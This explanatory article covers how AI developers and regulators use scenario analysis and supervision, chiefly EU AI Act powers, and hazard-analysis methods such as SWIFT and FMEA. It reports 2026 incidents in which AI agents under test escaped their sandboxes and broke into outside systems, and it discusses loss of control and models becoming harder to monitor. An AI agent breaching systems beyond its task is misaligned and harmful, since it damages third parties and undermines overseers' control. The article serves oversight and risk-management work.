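# Scenario analysis in the dialogue between AI developers and their regulators

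## What scenario analysis and supervisory dialogue are

Scenario analysis means working through a hypothetical chain of events to see what would fail, what the consequences would be, and what would stop the chain. Companies that build advanced AI models (developers, or "providers" in EU law) use it to look for ways their systems could cause harm. Regulators use the results to question the companies. This questioning is a supervisory dialogue when it is continuous and mostly confidential, and the regulator can act on the answers. Both practices are older than AI. Nuclear strategists and oil planners developed scenario analysis, and bank examiners developed supervision.

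An exchange from 2026 shows scenario analysis and supervisory dialogue together. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. An agent is a model with a goal and tools, such as a web browser or the means to run code, that let it act as well as answer. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Both companies had told the European Commission privately before they went public, according to officials cited in CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* (2026). One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

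The European Commission approached OpenAI and Anthropic in October and asked, among other things, whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. On 6 November it asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* is correct, the Commission also wanted to know how the firms had changed their risk assessments since the incidents.

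Most of those questions concern the past. Put into the conditional, they become the subject of scenario analysis: what would happen if an agent under test reached a stranger's server? To answer, a developer has to write down a chain of events. One version, loosely based on KultureGeek's account of the Anthropic incidents, might go like this:

1. An outside contractor sets up a simulated network for a hacking test and leaves a real internet connection open by mistake.
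2. The agent looks for a target and finds a real server with a weak password.
3. It logs in and carries on with its task.
4. Nobody at the developer is watching outgoing traffic that weekend.
5. The server's owner notices on Monday and has no idea whom to call.

At each line, someone can ask what would have stopped the chain of events there. A check of the contractor's network would have stopped it at the first line, an alarm on outgoing traffic at the fourth, and a published emergency contact at the fifth. Each missing measure is a failure mode, a particular way in which a system, safeguard or organisation can fail.

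### Neighbouring methods, on the same case

Several other kinds of work look similar, and the differences start to matter once a regulator relies on the output.

A forecaster would give a probability, say a 20% chance that some agent under test enters an outside system within the year. Whoever writes down the five steps makes only the weaker claim that the steps are consistent with one another and that the developer ought to have an answer to them. Pierre Wack, one of the founders of scenario planning at the oil company Shell, preferred the weaker claim because he observed that forecasts tend to be wrong when people need them most. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) explains that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will be much like today, so they do reasonably well until something major changes. That objection matters in a field where people worry about the first incident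 of its kind, though it doesn't make anybody's scenarios right.

Sensitivity analysis needs a calculation to work on. Suppose (all the numbers here are invented) that a developer makes 50,000 test runs a year, that the agent gets out in one run in 10,000, and that an alarm lets staff stop 80% of those escapes before any harm. The expected number of intrusions per year is

$$50{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times (1 - 0.80) = 1.$$

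An analyst can then change one input at a time. If the alarm works 95% of the time, the figure falls to 0.25. If instead the agent gets out once in 1,000 runs, the figure rises to 10. The analyst learns which guess to check first, but won't discover a step that is missing from the formula.

In a stress test, the developer sets a severe scenario and finds out whether the organisation can withstand it. For example, several hundred agents might escape on the same night, as happened in the Hugging Face attack, while the engineer on call does not answer the phone. The developer then tests whether the remaining staff can cut off every agent within an hour.

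A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works back to its possible causes. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that an OpenAI agent looking for information on public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June, and that the Australian government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify it. A developer could start from a similar failure, in which a government hears about an intrusion three months late, and ask what would have to be true for that to happen. Perhaps nobody reads the logs, staff report only confirmed damage, or lawyers delay the notification. These are guesses of the kind the method produces, not findings about OpenAI. Starting from the failure stops the people in charge from picking a scenario they already know they would survive.

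A tabletop exercise is a discussion and requires no calculations. The head of security, a lawyer and perhaps an official from the regulator sit in a room. A facilitator tells them that a system administrator they have never heard of has just posted about an intruder, and they have to say what they would do next. Then the facilitator gives them the next piece of news.

A model evaluation, by contrast, is an experiment on the model itself. Testers might deliberately leave a gap in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and count the runs in which the agent goes through it. Unlike a discussion, this produces evidence about actual behaviour, but only under the conditions the testers thought to set up. In this case, the agents got out during evaluations, so the tests meant to measure the danger needed a scenario analysis of their own.

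*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting where people will use it. A safety case has four parts. Here the objective might be that hacking tests pose no unacceptable risk to other people's computers. The argument would be that the agent can't reach those computers and that staff would stop it quickly if it did. The evidence would include attempts to break the sandbox, evaluation results and the scenario analysis. The scope would name the networks and safeguards to which the case applies.

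The five-step story falls outside the safety case's scope because the argument was not about a network that a contractor had miswired. Every sentence of the safety case could therefore be true and the agent could still end up on the stranger's server. Buhl and colleagues do put the burden of proof on the developer, saying that reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. They also acknowledge critics who think safety cases give false assurance, and concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners consider it effective.

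### Supervision

The exchange is supervisory because officials can gather information from a firm and have discretion over what to do with it. Peter Wills puts these two powers at the core of supervision in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*.

Wills's model is the bank supervisor, who can read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at any level and look at new products before they go to market, all without first opening an investigation. The supervisor then uses judgement to choose a response, which can be informal advice, a required change of practice, a delayed launch or formal enforcement. For AI, Wills would have legislators bar any developer that does not submit to supervision from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a threshold amount of computing power. Supervisors would start with regular reports from the firms and could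 then ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings and, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

The European exchange partly fits this description. It moved from private briefings to formal requests for information, which the Commission's AI Office had first used on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Bloomberg's sources said that by early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both firms, but the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. Britain's data-protection regulator claims the looser kind of contact, telling reporters that it has "regular proactive supervisory engagement" with developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to LBC's *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents*.

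Why would this suit AI? Part of the answer in Wills is speed, since detailed rules go out of date quickly. Part of it is that many of the worst risks are still speculative, and a government may want to watch them before it restricts anybody. But the main reason for present purposes is that the firm knows more than the state. He points to aviation safety, nuclear power, and food and drug safety as fields with the same imbalance, where supervision is well established. A supervisor with access can also learn about capabilities that a developer has seen internally and not announced. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) reaches a similar place from a different direction. If the law requires only that frontier systems be "safe and secure", then somebody has to decide what counts, and that somebody needs access to information and a good deal of discretion. (Frontier here means the most capable systems;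 the proposal would leave the vast majority of AI systems under lighter rules.)

Scenarios help with the imbalance in technical knowledge between officials and developers. An official can ask who would have noticed a problem at the fourth step of a scenario without understanding how the developer connects its agents. The developer has to supply the technical detail, and if it has none, both sides find out.

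Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists, however, that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A regulator with the power to gather information can get only what the firm has. If nobody kept the logs, the firm's honest reply is that it doesn't know. The supervisor can still insist on better logs, but this differs somewhat from a situation in which the firm has information that the state lacks.

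Wills acknowledges the dangers of supervision. Discretion is in tension with the rule of law and can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions. Supervisors may become too deferential to the industry, especially one that can pay them far more than the public sector does. Firms may not know how to comply. Zealous officials may obstruct useful innovation, and their remit may expand over time. An agency that holds developers' secrets also becomes a target for hackers. Wills doesn't think these dangers rule out supervision, but his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, still sets a fairly demanding test: governments should use supervision only where no other approach can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of discretion, and supervision could actually achieve it.

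Two of those dangers seem worse when the discussion is about scenarios. A file of detailed, plausible ways to defeat a developer's safeguards would be among the most attractive things to steal from a regulator. And an official who can't judge whether a step in a scenario is realistic will have to defer to the developer, even if everyone involved is honest.

### Where the two practices come from

Scenario planning started in the late 1940s. According to the magazine strategy+business, Herman Kahn, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research organisation, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. He could not predict this statistically because there was no series of past nuclear wars to extrapolate from.

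*How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023) recounts that Shell set up a long-term planning activity based on Kahn's method in 1965 and seemed to have anticipated the crisis when it came. It is harder to say how much the scenarios helped. *Scenario planning*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, reports only as a claim that they let Shell cope better than its competitors, and one company in one crisis is weak evidence either way. According to the same overview, Arie de Geus, who headed strategic planning at Shell, found that scenarios were useful mainly because of the decision-making that followed. If he was right, a regulator should care more about what a developer changed after writing its scenarios than about how good the scenarios are.

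Bank supervision emerged during the American Civil War and took its current form as a result of the Great Depression, according to two Wharton School professors who recommend it as the best framework for overseeing AI labs. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a reply on the personal blog A Plebe's Site, points out that examiners failed to prevent the collapse of Silvergate, Signature and First Republic. The post is a polemic, but those failures do count against assuming that an examiner with access will foresee trouble.

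### Three purposes

A developer can work through the five-step story to find failures, estimate a risk or rehearse a response. The purpose determines how much anyone should trust the result.

Scenario analysis tolerates implausible scenarios best when it is used to find failures. If a far-fetched scenario leads someone to check whether the contractor's network goes through the company firewall, and it doesn't, the security hole is real. But finding no failures doesn't prove that the system is sound, because the participants may have lacked imagination. Methods such as the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a group session built around prompt words, exist partly to make the search less dependent on who attends.

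Estimating risk requires much more, because the list of routes has to be nearly complete and each route needs a number. A forgotten route adds nothing to the total, so omissions always lower the estimate. Suppose the invented calculation from earlier, which gave one intrusion a year, covered only the developer's own machines. A contractor runs another 5,000 tests, the agent escapes its network once in 100 runs, and it has no alarm. That adds 50 intrusions, so the true figure is 51. Escapes that frequent would soon expose the mistake, but a rare, high-impact failure (one too infrequent to have a useful statistical record and severe enough that a single occurrence matters) might not expose it until too late.

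A rehearsal can be useful even if its scenario turns out to be wrong. Staff who have practised warning a stranger about an intrusion through a weak password can do the same when the agent has used an unknown software flaw instead. The late notice to Australia was a failure of response, and a developer could have practised giving notice without foreseeing the break-in. Participants learn whether they know whom to call, who has the authority to shut the agents down and how long it takes. They learn almost nothing about how likely an agent is to get out, so a smooth tabletop exercise is not evidence that the risk is low.

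## What the law lets regulators ask, and when

In the European Union, developers' duty to write scenarios comes from a voluntary code, but the AI Act of 2024 gives regulators the legal power to ask about them. The Act requires companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

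The code is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its Safety and Security chapter, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out one way to meet the Act's duties on systemic risk. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Meta is the best-known company that hasn't signed, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, and can expect more questions about how it does so. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have the systemic-risk duties.

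### From the list of risks to the Model Report

A developer starts with a list. Under Measure 2.1 it collects possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on past incidents, near misses and anything the AI Office has passed on. It then considers what each risk is like (whether it could outpace any response, for example, or set off other risks) and where it could come from, such as a model's hacking skill, its access to tools or a tendency to disregard the law. Four risks go on the final list whatever this analysis turns up:

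- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The story of the agent on the contractor's miswired network would probably fall under loss of control. A developer could object that one intrusion through a weak password is too small to count as a systemic risk. That may well be right, but the objection would be weaker if several hundred agents did the same thing on one night.

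The next step is writing the scenarios, which the Code covers in one sentence. Under Measure 2.2, signatories develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail", for each risk on the list. The glossary adds little, defining a systemic risk scenario as one in which a systemic risk might materialise, and "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. There is no minimum number or template. The measure doesn't require a scenario to name who acts, which safeguard fails or how the developer would find out, nor does it require anyone outside the company to read the scenarios.

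The drafters were precise elsewhere in the chapter. A developer must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation. Twenty business days counts as enough time for most evaluations. A developer must also plan its security against outside attackers equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

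A fixed number of scenarios would be easy to game, because a developer required to write ten per risk might pad the list to reach ten. An official who wants more scenarios can also cite one of the Code's recitals (the introductory principles), which says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least "state of the art", defined in the glossary as ahead of accepted industry practice. But Measure 2.2 does not contain that phrase, while the later measures on modelling and estimating risk do. If a developer has written two thin scenarios for loss of control, the text does not settle whether more are needed, so the official has to argue from the purpose of the Code.

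This matters more than it might seem, because later duties depend on the scenarios. When testers try to bring out a model's full abilities, they must at least match the skills of the people who misuse it in the relevant scenario. A developer whose cyberattack scenario features a bored teenager therefore faces a lower minimum than one whose scenario features a criminal group. (The same appendix calls for state-of-the-art testing techniques in any case, so the saving may be small.)

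Scenarios also affect whether a new model needs independent external evaluation. A developer may skip this evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different scenario, if the model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks (apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk), and if there is no other known reason to think the risk has risen. The benchmark condition probably excludes most new flagship models, but a developer that considers fewer scenarios can more easily meet the scenario condition.

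Measure 3.3 requires a risk model, built on the scenarios, that specifies the pathways by which the harm might come about. For the contractor's network, the pathway would run from the open connection to the stranger's server, and the developer would draw on its evaluations and incident records for evidence about each step. Measure 3.4 adds an estimate of probability and severity. The Code accepts "moderate", "unlikely" combined with "high", or a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros, so two developers could both comply and submit estimates that nobody can compare.

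Under Measure 4.1 the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, and here the connection to the scenarios becomes rather weak. For the four mandatory risks, it must define tiers in terms of what the model can do. It may add risk estimates to those tiers, but it doesn't have to. A contractor's wiring mistake is not a capability of the model, so a tier might not register it at all. The developer does have to take its earlier analysis into account, and it must apply a safety margin that allows for several kinds of error:

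- the model may improve after the assessment
- the tests may have understated its abilities, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past
- somebody, or the model itself, may get round the safeguards

The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. If the risk turns out to be unacceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment, including the scenarios.

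The AI Office learns about all this from the Model Report, the document in which a signatory reports a model's risks and safeguards. Commitment 7 describes the report's contents at length but never mentions scenarios by name. The closest requirement, in Measure 7.3, is to describe the results of the risk modelling, and a developer could arguably meet it with a summary too general for a reader to reconstruct any scenario. However, a developer that claims the "similarly safe or safer" exemption must address scenarios indirectly, because justifying the claim means explaining why it foresees no materially different scenario.

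Measure 7.2 may be more useful to an official because it requires the developer to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for going ahead would no longer hold. This is close to a reverse stress test. For example, a developer might state that its case fails if an outside contractor's test network has a live internet connection. If such a condition occurs and materially undermines the case, the developer has to update the report. Serious incidents and near misses, including those involving a similar model, can also require an update.

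Timing is a further weakness. Developers must normally submit the report by the time the model goes on the market, but those the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can submit the full version up to 15 business days late. The interim version must include the case for going ahead but can omit the risk modelling. Officials might therefore not see the modelling results until three weeks after release.

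The Code requires scenarios but only implies that the regulator will see them. An official who wants the originals has to ask. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can produce evidence on request. This requirement seems to cover scenario files, although the measure doesn't list them.

### The ladder of contact

The AI Office starts with informal exchanges that it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes them as "a first tool of choice" and says that the Office will continue and, if anything, intensify them now that it has formal powers. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that reached the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according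 to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so the Office may not yet be able to ask some questions about older models.

| Step | What officials can do |
|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Ask informally about risks and practices |
| Structured dialogue (Articles 91, 92 and 93) | Hold a more formal conversation before a request for information, a demand for model access or a corrective measure |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and further information by a deadline |
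| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Officials don't have to take these steps in order, and both kinds of dialogue are optional. The AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or after the Act's scientific panel, a body of independent experts, issues an alert about systemic risk.

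According to Mondaq, a request for information must state its legal basis and purpose and specify what the Commission wants. It can cover documents and any additional information needed to show compliance. That would appear to include every loss-of-control scenario written for a particular model, with dates. It is less clear whether the Commission could force a developer to analyse a new scenario that the company had never considered, and a company's lawyers might argue that Article 91 doesn't cover requests for new analysis. In a dialogue, an official can ask for that analysis and the developer can decline.

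Published sources disagree about the maximum fine for refusing a formal request. Christoph gives 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, while Mondaq gives 3% or €15 million. Mondaq's figure fits Article 101, which sets the same ceiling for ignored requests and misleading answers as for other breaches by these developers. The 7% in Anews' *EU tech chief says bloc well equipped to fend off rogue AI* (2026) is the Act's maximum for prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring, and doesn't apply here.

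Officials could use an evaluation to check parts of a scenario against the model. For instance, they could place the agent in a mock network with one connection left open and count how often it logs in to a neighbouring server. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), their access can extend to source code, the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and the infrastructure that runs the model, and it can match or exceed the access of the developer's own employees. They can also require the developer to switch off logging of their activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. That would make it harder for the developer to see which scenario they are testing and prepare the model for it.

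In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. It needs a risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. An alarming scenario would not be enough by itself, but a developer's failure to assess an obvious one might be, because the law requires developers to assess systemic risk. Before the Commission fines anyone, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. These rules have applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

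According to Christoph, if a developer commits to specific changes during a structured dialogue on corrective measures, the Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter. He thinks this could get results without years of litigation, provided the commitments aren't vague. This may be the most promising part of the ladder for scenario analysis. The Code doesn't say how many scenarios to write or what to put in them, but a developer could promise, for example, to write and update a scenario for each outside contractor that hosts its tests, and the Commission could then enforce that promise.

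The Commission's position was weaker a few months earlier. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to the GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while "four to five meetings" with Anthropic had produced no access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission could not compel Anthropic to provide access. Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

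The bigger constraint now may be staffing. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety. The Code's chairs wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. When the Code came out, they also complained that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning frontier developments and considering what they meant for its work. An office without such people will struggle to think of a scenario that a developer has missed. There are signs of improvement. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Office presented the Act's Advisory Forum with a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research in November 2026.

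### The requests of August and November 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late for the first letters, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. The later date probably comes from publicity about the requests. Judging from Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), Commissioner Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

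More than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, received letters. According to Mondaq, more than 30 firms that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues got questions about copyright and transparency, while developers of advanced models got separate questions about safety and security. According to other reports, the whole group of 30 got safety questions. Mätzler's account is closer to Mondaq's, since he says that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their special duties.

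Virkkunen told ECO that the safety questions dealt with outside testing of models and monitoring after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, a company blog post, adds that the Commission asked how developers would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and what they had done about outside evaluators' recommendations. None of these accounts mentions a request for scenarios. Some of the questions could still lead developers to provide them, because a company can hardly explain how it protects a model from theft by an AI system without describing how such a theft might happen.

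On 6 November, Virkkunen sent follow-up questions about the agent incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic only. She asked which models had behaved unexpectedly, because the companies' incident reports had not given her an overall picture. Uuk relays a longer list from the Commission spokesperson, including changes to the companies' security and safety practices and reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

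The question about monitoring is the closest the Commission is known to have come to asking for a scenario. If staff can no longer follow what a model is doing, any scenario that relies on someone noticing the problem partway through needs rewriting. The Commission also asked both firms about changed risk assessments. A signatory of the Code should find this easy to answer, because after a serious incident that undermines the case for a model, it must update its Model Report and log what changed and why. A developer that has to write that explanation from scratch when the Commission asks may have missed this duty.

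The Act may not cover these incidents, because the agents were under test and some legal experts think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research.

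The best time to ask what would happen if an agent escaped is before it does, but on the official's reading the rules don't yet apply then. Signatories of the Code have promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development, which gives the AI Office a basis for asking them earlier. A developer that hasn't signed could refuse to answer, and the courts would have to decide whether it was entitled to.

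As of early December 2026, the Commission had not opened the formal proceedings it was reportedly planning, and Bloomberg's sources thought the decision could slip to January. Proceedings would make fines possible, but the Commission doesn't need them to ask further questions or evaluate a model. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups urged EU leaders to use the full range of enforcement measures, up to fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to check what developers claim about themselves.

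### The United States and Britain

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, entitles the state to much less information. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. It is uncertain whether EU rules cover internal use, since a company can use a model internally long before it reaches the market.

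California's law implies scenarios in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control, and which either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Assessing such a risk is hard without working through how it might happen. But the developer sends the Office a summary, and the statute sets up no dialogue in which the Office could ask for the chain of events behind it.

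New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody has had to comply with its main duties. Like California's law, it calls for published frameworks and reports of safety incidents, and it implies the use of scenarios without explicitly requiring it. Unlike California, New York is placing its new AI oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. This could become important for supervision because the department's staff have experience questioning firms about hypothetical crises, though the new office would need access to developers' internal documents to make much use of that experience.

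Federal arrangements are voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with developers. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord cannot be enforced in court. Scenarios are not among the topics it lists, and though an auditor might still ask for them, the company could refuse.

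Britain has no frontier AI statute, so developers have no legal duty there to write scenarios or show them to anybody. Yet in May 2026, when the Commission was still holding meetings about Mythos, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body in Europe that had tested the model directly, according to The Decoder. The Code's chairs cited the institute as an example of how to hire technical experts, but noted that it has no regulation to enforce. Its access depends on developers' consent, and if a developer doesn't want to discuss a particular scenario, the institute has no formal power to request it.

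## Finding failure modes and writing the scenarios

The EU Code requires developers to write scenarios but does not specify how to find them. Safety specialists in transport, nuclear power and the armed forces have had the same problem for decades, and their methods are mostly organised ways of asking what could go wrong. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is one of the quickest.

### A SWIFT session

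Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, is about to test how well an agent can hack. A contractor builds and hosts the test network, which should have no connection to the internet. A facilitator meets for two hours with five people: the engineer who will run the test, the engineer on call that weekend, a lawyer, a manager who can approve spending, and the contractor's technician who configures the network. The technician is probably the most useful participant and the easiest to forget to invite.

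They begin by setting a boundary. Here the session covers the period from ordering the network to switching it off, including the contractor's work and the weekend shift. It leaves out theft of the model, which needs its own session. Potts, Anderson and colleagues observed in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014) that the choice of boundary considerably affects what a session finds. If the group had drawn the boundary around Larkfield's own computers, nobody would have asked about the contractor.

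Potts and colleagues ran their session at a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They gave the participants a diagram of the steps in the service's work, such as inviting a patient and scheduling an appointment. Larkfield's group can use a plain list: order the network, build it, check it, start the agent, watch the alarms, and shut everything down.

The group then picks its prompt words. A quality specialist's blog post, *Structured What-If Technique as a Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), suggests looking for the wrong person, place, thing, information, time, process or amount, and for failures of equipment, control or detection. A company that already sorts its past incidents by cause can use those categories as prompts.

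At each step of the work, the facilitator uses a prompt to form a question that begins with "what if". At the clinic, where the first step was to obtain the list of patients, the facilitators asked what would happen if nobody obtained it, then asked about the effects. Somebody writes down the answers. Part of Larkfield's record might look like this:

| Prompt | What if... | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard today | Action |
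|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong place | the test network has a live internet connection? | The contractor reused another client's settings | The agent can reach strangers' computers | The contractor's written confirmation | Larkfield checks the isolation itself before each run |
| Wrong thing | another client's machines are on the same network? | The contractor shares equipment to save money | The agent may attack a machine that isn't part of the test | A clause in the contract | Get a list of everything connected, and inspect it |
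| Wrong time | the alarm comes late? | Alerts go into a summary email | The test runs on for hours or days | None | Send network alerts to the on-call phone |
| Failure of control | the engineer on call can't stop the test? | Only the contractor has the administrator password | Staff lose time looking for a phone number | The contractor's office-hours helpdesk | Give the engineer a way to stop the test, and practise using it |

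The existing safeguards in the table look weak. The written confirmation and the contract clause might help Larkfield's lawyers afterwards, but they wouldn't stop an agent, and the helpdesk is closed when the test runs.

Finally, the group ranks the risks it has found and gives each action an owner and a deadline. The clinic's staff listed 61 risks and picked three as especially important. In another hospital study, a SWIFT group found 102 risks and judged that its top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the total estimated risk, according to the review *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*. That total includes only the risks the group thought of, so the percentage doesn't measure how much it missed.

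The last step of the blog post's procedure is to pass the most serious findings to a slower or more quantitative method. *Beyond FMEA* (Card, Ward and Clarkson, 2012) likewise describes SWIFT as a method to use alone or as a first stage.

### What the other methods would find

The slower method they mean is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). An analyst breaks the system into parts or steps, lists every way each one could fail, and records the causes and effects. FMEA is good at catching dull, single-component failures that nobody would bother to mention in a brainstorm.

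Public Health Wales' *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis Toolkit* has users multiply scores for occurrence, detection and severity, and give low priority to failures with a low total. Suppose Larkfield scores each from 1 to 10, where a high detection score means that staff would probably miss the failure. Misfiled test reports are common, fairly hard to spot and harmless, so they score 10 × 6 × 1 = 60. A live internet connection is rare, easier to spot and very serious, so it also scores 2 × 3 × 10 = 60. Anyone who uses these scores for rare, high-impact failures should therefore look at severity separately.

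Potts and colleagues compared SWIFT with a healthcare version of FMEA at the same clinic service on the same day. Two groups of five people, matched by job, each used one method. SWIFT took two hours and produced 61 risks, while FMEA took six hours, including lunch, and produced 72. Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other. Neither list overlapped much with what the service had already learned from incident investigations, staff interviews and its governance board.

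The lists may differ because different people made them, rather than because the methods catch different things. In an earlier study that Potts and colleagues cite, two groups applied FMEA to the same process and agreed on only a few risks. The clinic experiment had one group per method, so it can't separate the two explanations. The same facilitators also ran both sessions, which would tend to make the lists more alike than they would otherwise be.

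A trick from ecology gives a rough idea of how much both groups missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If the two clinic lists shared 30 risks, about the most that "less than half" of 61 allows, the estimated total is

$$\frac{61 \times 72}{30} \approx 146,$$

but the groups together found only 103 different risks. A smaller overlap would widen the gap. The formula assumes that every risk is equally easy to find, which is false and usually makes the estimate too low. It's a crude calculation about a single clinic, but it suggests that Larkfield should spend any spare hours on a second session with different people before it makes the first one longer. Alan Card, who co-wrote *Beyond FMEA*, told Relias Media's *A new way to figure out what went wrong* that nothing indicates FMEA's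 extra time leads to better results. He is an advocate of SWIFT, but the clinic study gives no reason to contradict him.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) uses a stricter set of questions. According to Risky Thinking's *Guide Words*, the analyst lists the parameters of an activity and asks whether each could deviate in the ways given by guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "as well as". Outgoing traffic from Larkfield's test network should be zero, so asking about "more" leads the analyst to the live connection. Asking about "more" agents leads to a run with ten times as many as the staff planned to watch, which the SWIFT group hadn't considered. The method is tedious, because twenty parameters and seven guide words make 140 questions.

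HAZOP also requires a clear statement of what the system is supposed to do, which exists for a test network but hardly for a general-purpose model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point that engineers developed the classical methods for bounded, predictable systems, and that these methods are hard to apply to frontier models.

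System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, deals better with failures in which every part works as designed. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get, then asks when it would be dangerous to give each instruction, fail to give it, give it too late or withdraw it too soon. At Larkfield, the diagram would include the instruction to stop the test, and the analyst might find that Larkfield expects the contractor to give it while the contractor is waiting for Larkfield. Both firms are following their procedures, so a list of broken components would be empty. But STPA takes training and an accurate diagram, which a developer whose systems change every week may struggle to keep up to date.

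The pre-mortem takes much less work. The team imagines that the test has gone badly wrong, and each person spends a few minutes writing down why. People can then raise a worry without seeming to attack the plan, so the method suits problems that somebody knows about and hasn't mentioned. Experiments would have to show whether it works as well as its supporters think. It doesn't require anyone to go through the whole system, so the team will miss the fact that the contractor shares its equipment if nobody in the room knows about it.

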